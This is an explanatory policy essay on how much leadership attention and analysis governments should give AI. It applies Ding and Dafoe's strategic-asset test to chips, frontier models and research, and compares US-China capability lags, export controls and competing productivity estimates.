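# How much strategic attention AI warrants when its economic and military payoffs are uncertain

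## What has to be decided, and why it is hard

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, planning a delivery route or writing software. Since the early 2020s, much of the interest has been in large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out instructions. Governments and large companies buy these systems, write rules for them and watch how their rivals use them. It is unclear what they will gain from AI, which might raise output a little over many years or change which countries are rich and which armies win.

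Leaders have to decide how much strategic attention to give AI, and how much money to spend on the study that supports it, before they know whether the payoff will be very large or fairly modest. *Strategic attention* means the time, staff and authority that the top of a state or organisation gives to a matter, beyond routine management. For example, a head of government gives AI strategic attention by chairing a monthly meeting on it with the power to overrule departments, whereas renewing an office's software licences is routine management. The *payoff* is what an actor gains or loses from AI under a given plan in a given future.

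The United States and China face this question as the countries most likely to build the most capable systems. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that if the important thresholds require far more computing than anyone has invested so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. Smaller states would then have to think mostly about access and treaties, since they could fall further behind each year. If the thresholds require little computing, small states would instead have to worry that small groups could also develop destabilising military capabilities.

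Defence ministries face the question as buyers. Panter's *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes how the US Department of Defense has moved from using AI to manage battles towards using it for scenario planning and wargames that inform senior officials. For a bank or a hospital group the stakes are commercial, and the board must decide whether AI belongs on its own agenda or with the head of information technology. These organisations will not all need the same answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, notes that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

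### Attention, analysis and spending

When people say a government "takes AI seriously", they may mean that its leaders give AI their own time and authority, which is *strategic attention*. They may mean that it pays for *strategic analysis*, such as forecasts, scenarios and comparisons of plans meant to inform a large choice. Or they may mean that it spends money on AI itself, including chips, data centres, software and the people who run them.

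Studying AI costs far less than investing in it. Pruet and colleagues put US private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, and the US defence budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025. If the Department of Defense employed ten full-time analysts to study what AI means for it, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, they would cost $3 million a year, about 0.002 per cent of that budget. Leaders' time is much scarcer. A cabinet that meets forty times a year for two hours has eighty hours in total, so spending ten on AI leaves an eighth less time for everything else.

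Some kinds of analysis are also getting faster and cheaper, but a minister's time is still scarce. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their report in late 2025 and put their own effort into directing, checking and revising it, which included removing citations to papers that did not exist. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human ones on standard questions about world events. A team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Strategists save less than this suggests, because choosing between plans requires conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and Alexander lists whether AI can make good ones as an open question.

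A government can spend heavily on AI with very little thought from its leaders, and get little for the money. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that has the technology but cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A government can also study AI with great care and conclude that it should buy little for now, which could be the right choice.

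### Too much attention and too little

A government that gives AI too much attention wastes money and authority on hype. Panter describes defence companies that have marketed language models as ready to replace the human analysts who piece together sensitive intelligence. These companies often fail to mention that the models tend to state false things confidently, and that such work needs large, clean and secure sets of training data, which the Department of Defense often lacks. An armed force that believes the companies' claims becomes overconfident and may build new weaknesses into its own systems. Pruet and colleagues warn that a whole country could also invest too much in the wrong path for AI and fall behind countries that invested more wisely, perhaps in another technology altogether. Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation burdens start-ups more than established firms and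 may discourage researchers from pursuing inventions, in which case nobody will ever be able to count the inventions lost.

Heavy attention can also provoke rivals. Dafoe argues in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, that merely expecting some countries to rise and others to fall can lead countries to act aggressively and go to war. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with two nations, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to rough parity, while the laggard can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the laggard has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If AI can quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one, the laggard may see attacking as less harmful than waiting.

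However, the laggard has to act on what it believes about AI, and it forms those beliefs partly by watching the leader. A government that proclaims AI the key to lasting dominance and starts a crash programme gives its rivals a reason to fear a sudden and decisive lead, even if the technology is improving gradually. Quiet study is much less likely to alarm rivals than public declarations are, which is one practical reason to keep analysis separate from spending.

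A state that gives AI too little attention loses time that money cannot easily recover. Research programmes take years to mature and computing centres take years to build, as Sarma and colleagues observe, so a state that starts late stays behind for a while. Panter warns that a military that underrates a new technology may hand a decisive advantage to an opponent who adapts faster. An inattentive state may also be taken by surprise. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of cyberattacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away, as Regan (2026) reported for CNN in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. A ministry that reviews its security plans every three years could easily hold no review between such a warning and the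 arrival of the models.

Exaggerated fear of AI can lead to neglect too. Several research teams have found that language models, when asked about national security crises, escalate unpredictably and often end up using nuclear weapons. Panter ran a counter-study in which simple additions to the instructions, such as telling the model to be cautious, significantly reduced the escalation, and concludes that alarm over the earlier results could stall useful adoption. The counter-study shows that those results depend on how people set up the model. It doesn't show whether a cautious instruction would hold in a real crisis, which a defence ministry would want to know before relying on one.

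Many people think that too little attention is clearly the worse error, since a catastrophe does more harm than paying a few idle analysts. Sarma and colleagues present this argument but note its main weakness, that it can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a disaster that spending more might prevent. They also point out that people underweight the costs of overpreparing, which are spread out and come late, whereas a failure to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone. They suggest looking first for measures that would be useful in many different futures, such as hiring staff who know how to test AI systems. That seems right for cheap measures, but it gives no guidance on expensive ones that would be useful in only one future.

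An organisation can make both errors at once, giving too much attention to one part of the subject and too little to another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that governments may just react to whichever danger is prominent if they have no regular, accountable process for choosing what to prepare for. For example, a cabinet might hold six meetings on faked election videos and none on attacks against the power grid.

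### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners could settle much of this through ordinary budgeting if AI were a matter of *risk*, meaning that people could agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, an army might have 1,000 trucks and records showing that 4 per cent break down each month. It can expect about 40 breakdowns next month and stock parts for 60 to be safe, without needing to know which trucks will fail.

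*Deep uncertainty* exists when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would give them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States plans to build, which carry nuclear missiles and deter attack because enemies cannot find them. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The ten years to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. Before the last submarine was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected at the end of the fleet's life.

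The navy has to decide whether to plan for that without a record of earlier cases like the one the army has for its trucks. Experts also disagree about how AI would affect science. Some expect it to combine findings from scattered fields and automate experiments, while others think it could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories and so keeping those theories in use. Even two admirals who both put the chance at 5 per cent could differ over how much to spend on protection against it.

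More information does not always turn deep uncertainty into measurable risk. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

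### General-purpose technology, AGI and superintelligence

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is. A *general-purpose technology* is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Dafoe's examples include printing, steam engines, electricity and computers. Early versions often look harmless, Dafoe adds, like a slow prototype railway, but generations of improvement add up to a revolutionary effect. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call such technologies "normal" because they object to treating AI as something like a separate species, not because they think the effects are small.

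*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that performs at or above human level on most economically valuable work. Other definitions require AI to be as good as the best human professionals, or to pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods. The wording matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive work.

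Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when organisations use it widely and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use, can take a long time, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They would also be advising different people, since a model that can help to design a dangerous pathogen matters to a security service as soon as it exists, while a labour ministry can usually wait for signs in the employment figures.

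### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has advanced faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario from their research group in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In February 2026, they found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By July, their preliminary figure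 was nearer 75 per cent.

AI is progressing fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks on their own, carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. A government should not base a long-term plan on this result, because recent forecasts of AI's limits have held up poorly. The question has also reached the defence press, where Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the news site Defense One, reports experts saying that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

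The people Sarma and colleagues group as economic sceptics expect modest productivity gains for many years, because firms and public bodies change slowly however good the technology is. Others, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, take seriously the possibility that AI will break with history by automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years.

### The order of the steps

A decision-maker cannot wait for these camps to agree, but can work through the decision in steps, starting with the test that takes the least effort. If AI fails that test, the remaining steps are unnecessary.

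1. Test whether AI needs the attention of leaders at all, or whether departments and markets would handle it well enough without them.
2. Estimate the economic payoff and the military payoff separately, as ranges.
3. Check the comparisons with earlier technologies, and the forecasts, that support those ranges.
4. Weigh the possible plans, including how they would fare in futures whose probability experts dispute.
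5. Work out how much further analysis is worth its cost.
6. Give the work to named people with the authority to act, and check that they do it.
7. Choose *signposts*, observable events, named in advance, that trigger a review or change of plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

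## Testing whether AI needs the attention of national leaders

Most of what a country depends on never reaches its cabinet. Farmers and grain merchants keep the bakeries supplied, and an army's procurement office can buy machine guns without help from the head of government. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, set out a test for the exceptions. They call a good or technology *strategic* if a country needs attention from the highest levels of the state to protect its welfare against rival states. Their test is roughly this formula:

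Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. Freight transport, for example, contributes more to economic growth than high-end fashion does.

*Externality* measures how badly, from the country's point of view, firms and military services will handle the asset if left to themselves. In economics, an externality is an effect on people other than the one making the decision. A company that pays for basic research gets only part of the benefit, because other companies also use the results, so it does less research than would be best for the country. A navy may likewise underinvest in a technology that would mostly help the army.

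A *rivalrous externality* is an effect that firms or agencies ignore in their own decisions and that helps one nation relative to another. *Nationalization* here means the degree to which an externality helps one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because foreign hospitals soon use the results too.

### Why a large payoff is not enough

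Because Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors, an asset that scores zero on any one scores zero overall. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lasting lead over other brewers, but brewing adds little to national power. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily build or buy one. ITER, a fusion experiment run by 35 nations, is important and far too expensive for any firm to attempt, but all the members will share what they learn from it.

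Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality in states that have already internalised the weapons' effects, meaning that decision-makers take all those effects into account. A nuclear power has commands, budgets and laws for its weapons, so one more hour of the president's time may change very little. But those arrangements exist because earlier presidents gave the weapons a great deal of attention. A low score is a reason to leave working arrangements alone rather than dismantle them.

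A minister who argues that AI will add enormously to national income has argued only that AI is important. The minister still has to show that companies and departments would handle AI badly without the cabinet's involvement, and that rivals would gain as a result.

### How markets and armed forces fall short

Ding and Dafoe describe three patterns, which they call strategic logics, in which firms and military services neglect the national interest.

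The *cumulative* logic applies where early investment and experience make it hard for newcomers to enter. Aircraft engines have been an example since 1945. They require heavy research spending, and engineers learn to build each generation by building the one before, so China's defence firms still trail the top producers despite government support. Some of this knowledge is held by whole organisations, so a rival cannot learn to build stealth fighters by stealing the blueprints or even kidnapping the engineers. Private investors tend to avoid such long and risky projects, which gives the state a reason to invest.

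The *infrastructure* logic applies to technologies that benefit many users who never pay the inventor. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move to new jobs, factories produce on a larger scale and wholesalers ship fresh food over long distances. The railway companies earned only part of the value they created, so they had too little reason to build. Radar is a military example. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and was ahead of the British, but it did not tell the German air force about it. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected British bombers approaching to attack, but no fighters took off to meet them. The British started later but connected their radar to a working air defence system.

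The *dependency* logic applies to essential goods that an opponent could cut off. Germany needed nitrates to make explosives, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. In the First World War, a British naval blockade stopped the shipments to Germany. Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists had not found a way to make nitrogen compounds artificially. A German company buying Chilean nitrate in 1913 had no reason to factor the risk to the army into the price.

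One asset can fit all three patterns, as oil and computer chips do, and then the remedies may conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had to decide whether its ships should burn oil instead of coal. Oil would make them faster and extend their range, which would benefit the whole military, but Britain mined plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. Churchill chose oil. The decision needed someone responsible for both the fleet's performance and its supplies, because someone concerned with only one might have ignored the other.

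### How the United States misjudged its rivalry with Japan

Ding and Dafoe test their theory on the 1980s and early 1990s, when Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in several fields and the US government, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. They chose this period partly because people now compare the US-Japan rivalry with the US-China one and because enough time has passed to judge the lists.

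Some of the labels were too broad. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in high-tech industries, and many councils, commissions and institutes formed to study strategic technologies. The department had counted by industry, and its high-tech category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985–88 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

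The strategic label did more harm in the case of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, because it led to a policy. In 1986 the US government declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports to the United States from Japan and several other countries. National security was the main motive, and Ding and Dafoe find that lobbying by American toolmakers played little part. But many machine tools were standard models available from several countries. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan, and the limits held them back. The government would have done better to focus on a few specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated US imports.

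Biotechnology appeared on four influential lists, mostly for its medical uses. None of the reports checked whether the government already spent enough on it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did check, and it suggested considering a shift of funds from basic biomedical research to uses in farming, chemicals and waste management.

The same planners also missed things they should have caught. In November 1988 Avtex, a clothing company, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets. The stock of rayon would have run out before other suppliers could qualify to replace Avtex, so officials and aerospace executives had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. The Department of Defense had ranked technologies by how much they improved its weapons,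 a measure that would not have drawn attention to rayon.

Military software is the most useful comparison for AI because everyone agreed it was important. In 1990 the Department of Defense listed it among the 20 technologies most essential to American weapons. Yet the department's weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants, and software problems delayed some projects and led to the cancellation of others. The department tried to impose a single language, Ada, but the responsible office's budget peaked at $7 million and the services "ferociously resisted". The air force sent nobody to a conference on common standards, which left its new fighter, one of the most complex software projects of the time, outside the effort. Ada also cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving faster. One Pentagon executive later admitted that any existing language would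 have been a better choice.

American officials got some decisions right. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel, even though the steel market was far larger. They did so because supercomputer makers learned from each generation how to build the next, while steelmaking had become a standard process that other countries could copy.

The case is good evidence that lists of important technologies are poor guides to policy. One national panel had no definition of "critical" and left 13 people from government and industry to decide what counted. The case is much weaker evidence that a government using the formula would have grown richer or stronger. Ding and Dafoe picked the mistakes with hindsight and judged them by their own criteria, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove this larger claim. In machine tools, Japan's economic troubles later removed the danger anyway.

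### Scoring chips, models and research

The machine-tool case suggests that a government should score different parts of AI separately. The table gives illustrative scores from 0 to 1 for three parts, from the point of view of a great power. *Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Part of AI | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
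| Advanced chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Frontier models | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Openly published research | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Advanced chips score high on every factor because few factories can make them and a government can cut off a rival's supply. Frontier models have a lower externality score because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build them, and a lower nationalization score because rivals can imitate the results. Published research has large benefits that researchers cannot charge for, but anyone in any country can read it, so it scores high on externality and low on nationalization. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would give research 1.7 and frontier models 2.0, making research look nearly as strategic.

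These scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank things but the gaps between them have no fixed size. A score of 0.8 is higher than 0.4 but does not necessarily represent twice as much. Multiplying the scores can still rule assets out, because an asset that truly scores zero on one factor gets a product of zero however high its other scores are. It also ranks two assets reliably when one scores at least as high as the other on every factor. Chips beat frontier models in this way, so they would stay ahead on any scale that kept the same order.

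Frontier models have no such advantage over published research, which scores higher on externality. Suppose a second analyst agrees with every ranking in the table but gives research 0.45 for nationalization, still below the 0.5 for models. Research then scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.29 and overtakes models, which score 0.27. The order changes even though the analysts disagree only about the size of a gap that neither can measure. Multiplying the scores also compounds small errors. If each score for frontier models could be off by 0.1 in either direction, their product could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.42.

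The size of a product also doesn't show how much time leaders should spend on a technology. Chips score about 2.4 times as high as frontier models, but they don't necessarily warrant 2.4 times as many cabinet hours. A small country that makes neither would score both differently.

### How quickly rivals catch up with frontier models

In 2021 Ding and Dafoe concluded that all three logics apply to AI but that the infrastructure logic matters most. They argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, its benefits would spread over decades and private investors would capture only some of them. They thought the dependency logic, especially dependence on chips, received too much attention. Ding later expanded the argument about how benefits spread into a broader theory of technology and national power.

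If rivals can match a frontier model within months, owning the best model gives a country only a brief advantage, and much more depends on how well its firms and armed forces use the models available to them. That would support the 2021 conclusion. If the gap is widening instead, the argument that advantages accumulate deserves more weight.

The best public evidence comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because the strongest of them are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several other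 leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

The research group Epoch AI found similar lags on its own index of general ability. Its page *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag is longer for some skills that matter to security services, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

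The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for new tasks. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, all these estimates are under a year, while China has been trying to catch up in aircraft engines for decades, so the cumulative logic looks weak so far for frontier models.

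It is less clear whether the lag will stay short. American companies accuse Chinese ones of *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation explains most of the catching up, American companies could slow Chinese progress by guarding their models better. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its model Kimi K3 is strong because of original design work. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column for the Chinese news site Ifeng, She Zongming (2026) argues that the later K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because it improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences. One release is weak evidence, though, because Moonshot could have collected useful data before then.

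A short lead might also become more valuable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from a US research firm, identifies the main dispute as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, a three-month lead is worth little, and an analyst might cut the nationalization score for frontier models from 0.5 to 0.3, lowering the product to 0.16. If a three-month lead could be decisive, the score might rise to 0.9 and the product to 0.49. The speed of copying in 2026 cannot show which view is right, because companies have not yet built AI that designs its successors without human help.

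### How far China depends on foreign chips

The gap between the US and China looks very different in chips than in models. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as the American company Nvidia. Each of Huawei's best chips does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power in total. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because US export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest chips.

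Other measures give similar results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

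This is a stronger dependency than the 2021 verdict suggests, and leaders would be wrong to treat chips as a minor issue. But China has produced models only months behind the best with far less computing power, so cutting off chips has not given the United States a long lead in models. The cutoff may do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese firms can run, and therefore how widely they can use it.

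Ding and Dafoe's argument about neglect by private investors is also less convincing now for frontier models, which hardly lack money. It is more plausible where nobody can charge for the benefit, as with common software standards across an armed force. Ding and Dafoe cite a warning that military AI projects were cut off from the best civilian practice, much as the programming language Ada was in the 1980s.

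### Export controls and the cost of using a dependency

Ding and Dafoe use export controls to show how the logics can conflict in AI. In 2021, American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The United States could exploit China's dependence by banning sales, but its firms would lose revenue that pays for research, and European and Japanese competitors could take the Chinese orders. A ban based on the dependency logic would then weaken American companies in an industry where experience and scale bring further advantages.

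By 2026 the argument had moved to the chips themselves. Supporters of tighter controls want to protect the American lead while it may be decisive. Opponents argue that controls push China to make its own chips and that it is better to keep Chinese firms dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

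| US policy | China expands its chip output slowly | China expands its chip output quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. But if tighter controls cause China to expand quickly, the choice is between the top left and the bottom right of the table, and both give a fivefold lead. The United States would then have given up the sales without gaining a larger lead by 2030. Its lead would still be larger in the meantime, at 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 under looser controls, so the case for controls is much stronger for people who expect the next year or two to be decisive.

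China faces a choice rather like Churchill's. Buying foreign chips would help its companies now but keep the country dependent on them. In July 2026, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip to ease a shortage for training models, while still aiming for self-sufficiency (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). That month, a US official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). When deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent began in August, China licensed them case by case, and most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

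Export controls also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling, though trade records alone cannot prove it. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. A November 2026 rule now requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Even chips that stay out of Chinese hands can help Chinese developers. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026)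 argues that the infrastructure that secures America's advantage in chips also helps Chinese models spread.

No single company or agency has good reason to weigh all of this. Nvidia earns money from each sale and does not pay for any harm to national security, while an official who enforces the controls is not hurt by lost research. The November rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, but BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Whether or not the rule is wise, chip controls are a part of AI policy that clearly passes Ding and Dafoe's test.

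### Dangers that rivals share

Governments may still want to attend to some things that score low, as Ding and Dafoe accept. Their example is ozone, which is important and which markets neglect, but it gives no nation an advantage over another.

Some dangers from AI also threaten every country. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download the model, and the attacks would work on American and Chinese computers alike, so the nationalization score would be low. A government that applied the formula strictly would leave the problem to software companies, which do not bear most of the harm when criminals break into their customers' computers. Leaders therefore need to check separately for harms that fall on every country and that no company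 or ministry has enough reason to prevent.

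## Estimating the economic payoff

Most economists who estimate how much AI will add to national income use *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery makes 2 per cent more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 2 per cent. Others use *labour productivity*, or output per hour worked, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

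Haskel and Corrado cite published estimates that AI will add from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade. Many of these estimates come from one short formula, so a government can check them by examining its inputs.

### The task-based formula

The method treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as drafting contracts, answering customers' calls and laying bricks. The economist estimates four numbers and multiplies them:

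Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour's share of their cost × saving in labour cost

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His calculation is easiest to follow for $100 of national output.

1. AI could take over or speed up tasks that account for $19.90 of the $100.
2. Using AI would pay for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves $4.58.
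3. Labour accounts for 57 per cent of their cost, or $2.61.
4. AI saves 27 per cent of that labour cost, or $0.70.

If AI lets a country produce each $100 of output for $0.70 less after ten years, the gain is 0.7 per cent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, the full gain would be worth $210 billion a year by the tenth year.

The 27 per cent is the average of two early experiments, one with call-centre staff (14 per cent) and one with people doing professional writing (40 per cent). The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. This figure is probably the weakest of the four, because a firm can start using a language model without building a system.

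The exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who graded job tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Economists disagree about this share even before they make any predictions about AI, because they interpret the grades differently. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same grades for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and found that 40 per cent of the economy was exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. One of the five grades covers tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent, and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do only half of each task, and left these tasks out, while Arnon counted them at 70 per cent.

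Arnon adds a timetable for adoption, in which AI contributes 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at its peak in 2032, then less each year as firms run out of suitable tasks. Productivity is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. In this kind of model, AI makes the economy permanently larger, but growth returns almost to its old rate.

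### Why a newer estimate came out 28 times as large

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) put new experimental results into Acemoglu's formula and estimated a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, averaging about 26 minutes each. Some had one of 13 language models, chosen at random, and the others had no AI. The people with AI earned 81 per cent more per minute at a fixed rate per task, because they worked faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 per cent.

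Merali then extended that trend by five years, to the middle of the decade. Tasks would take 0.92⁵ = 66 per cent as long as with current models. A worker with AI would produce 1.81 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times as much as a worker without it, a boost of 175 per cent. The two calculations compare as follows:

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 19.9% | none |
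| Share worth automating | 23% | 100% | × 4.3 |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | none |
| Saving or boost per task | 27% | 175% | × 6.5 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | × 28 |

Merali assumes that AI is worth using for every exposed task because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That is reasonable for computing costs, but firms also have to reorganise work, train staff and check the models' output, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs.

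The 175 per cent figure has a different problem because it measures a gain in output, while the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much needs 36 per cent of the time for each task, a saving of 64 per cent. With that figure, the formula gives 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57, or about 7 per cent. The distinction matters much less for small effects, since a 27 per cent gain in output is a saving of 21 per cent.

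The 7 per cent estimate holds if people want the same mix of work as before, done with less labour. In practice they would probably buy more of whatever had become cheap. If spending on the exposed tasks stayed the same share of the economy, the gain would be about 12 per cent. It would reach 20 per cent only if each extra report or analysis were worth as much as the original ones, but a firm that needs one market report a month gets little from a second. Merali's evidence therefore supports a gain of about 7 to 12 per cent if AI is worth using for every exposed task, which is still at least ten times Acemoglu's figure.

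The cost saving is also capped at 0.199 × 0.57, or 11 per cent, which is the saving if AI did all the exposed tasks for free. Better AI could raise that cap only by extending to more tasks. Merali kept the exposed share from a 2023 assessment, so that share is the first number to update as AI improves.

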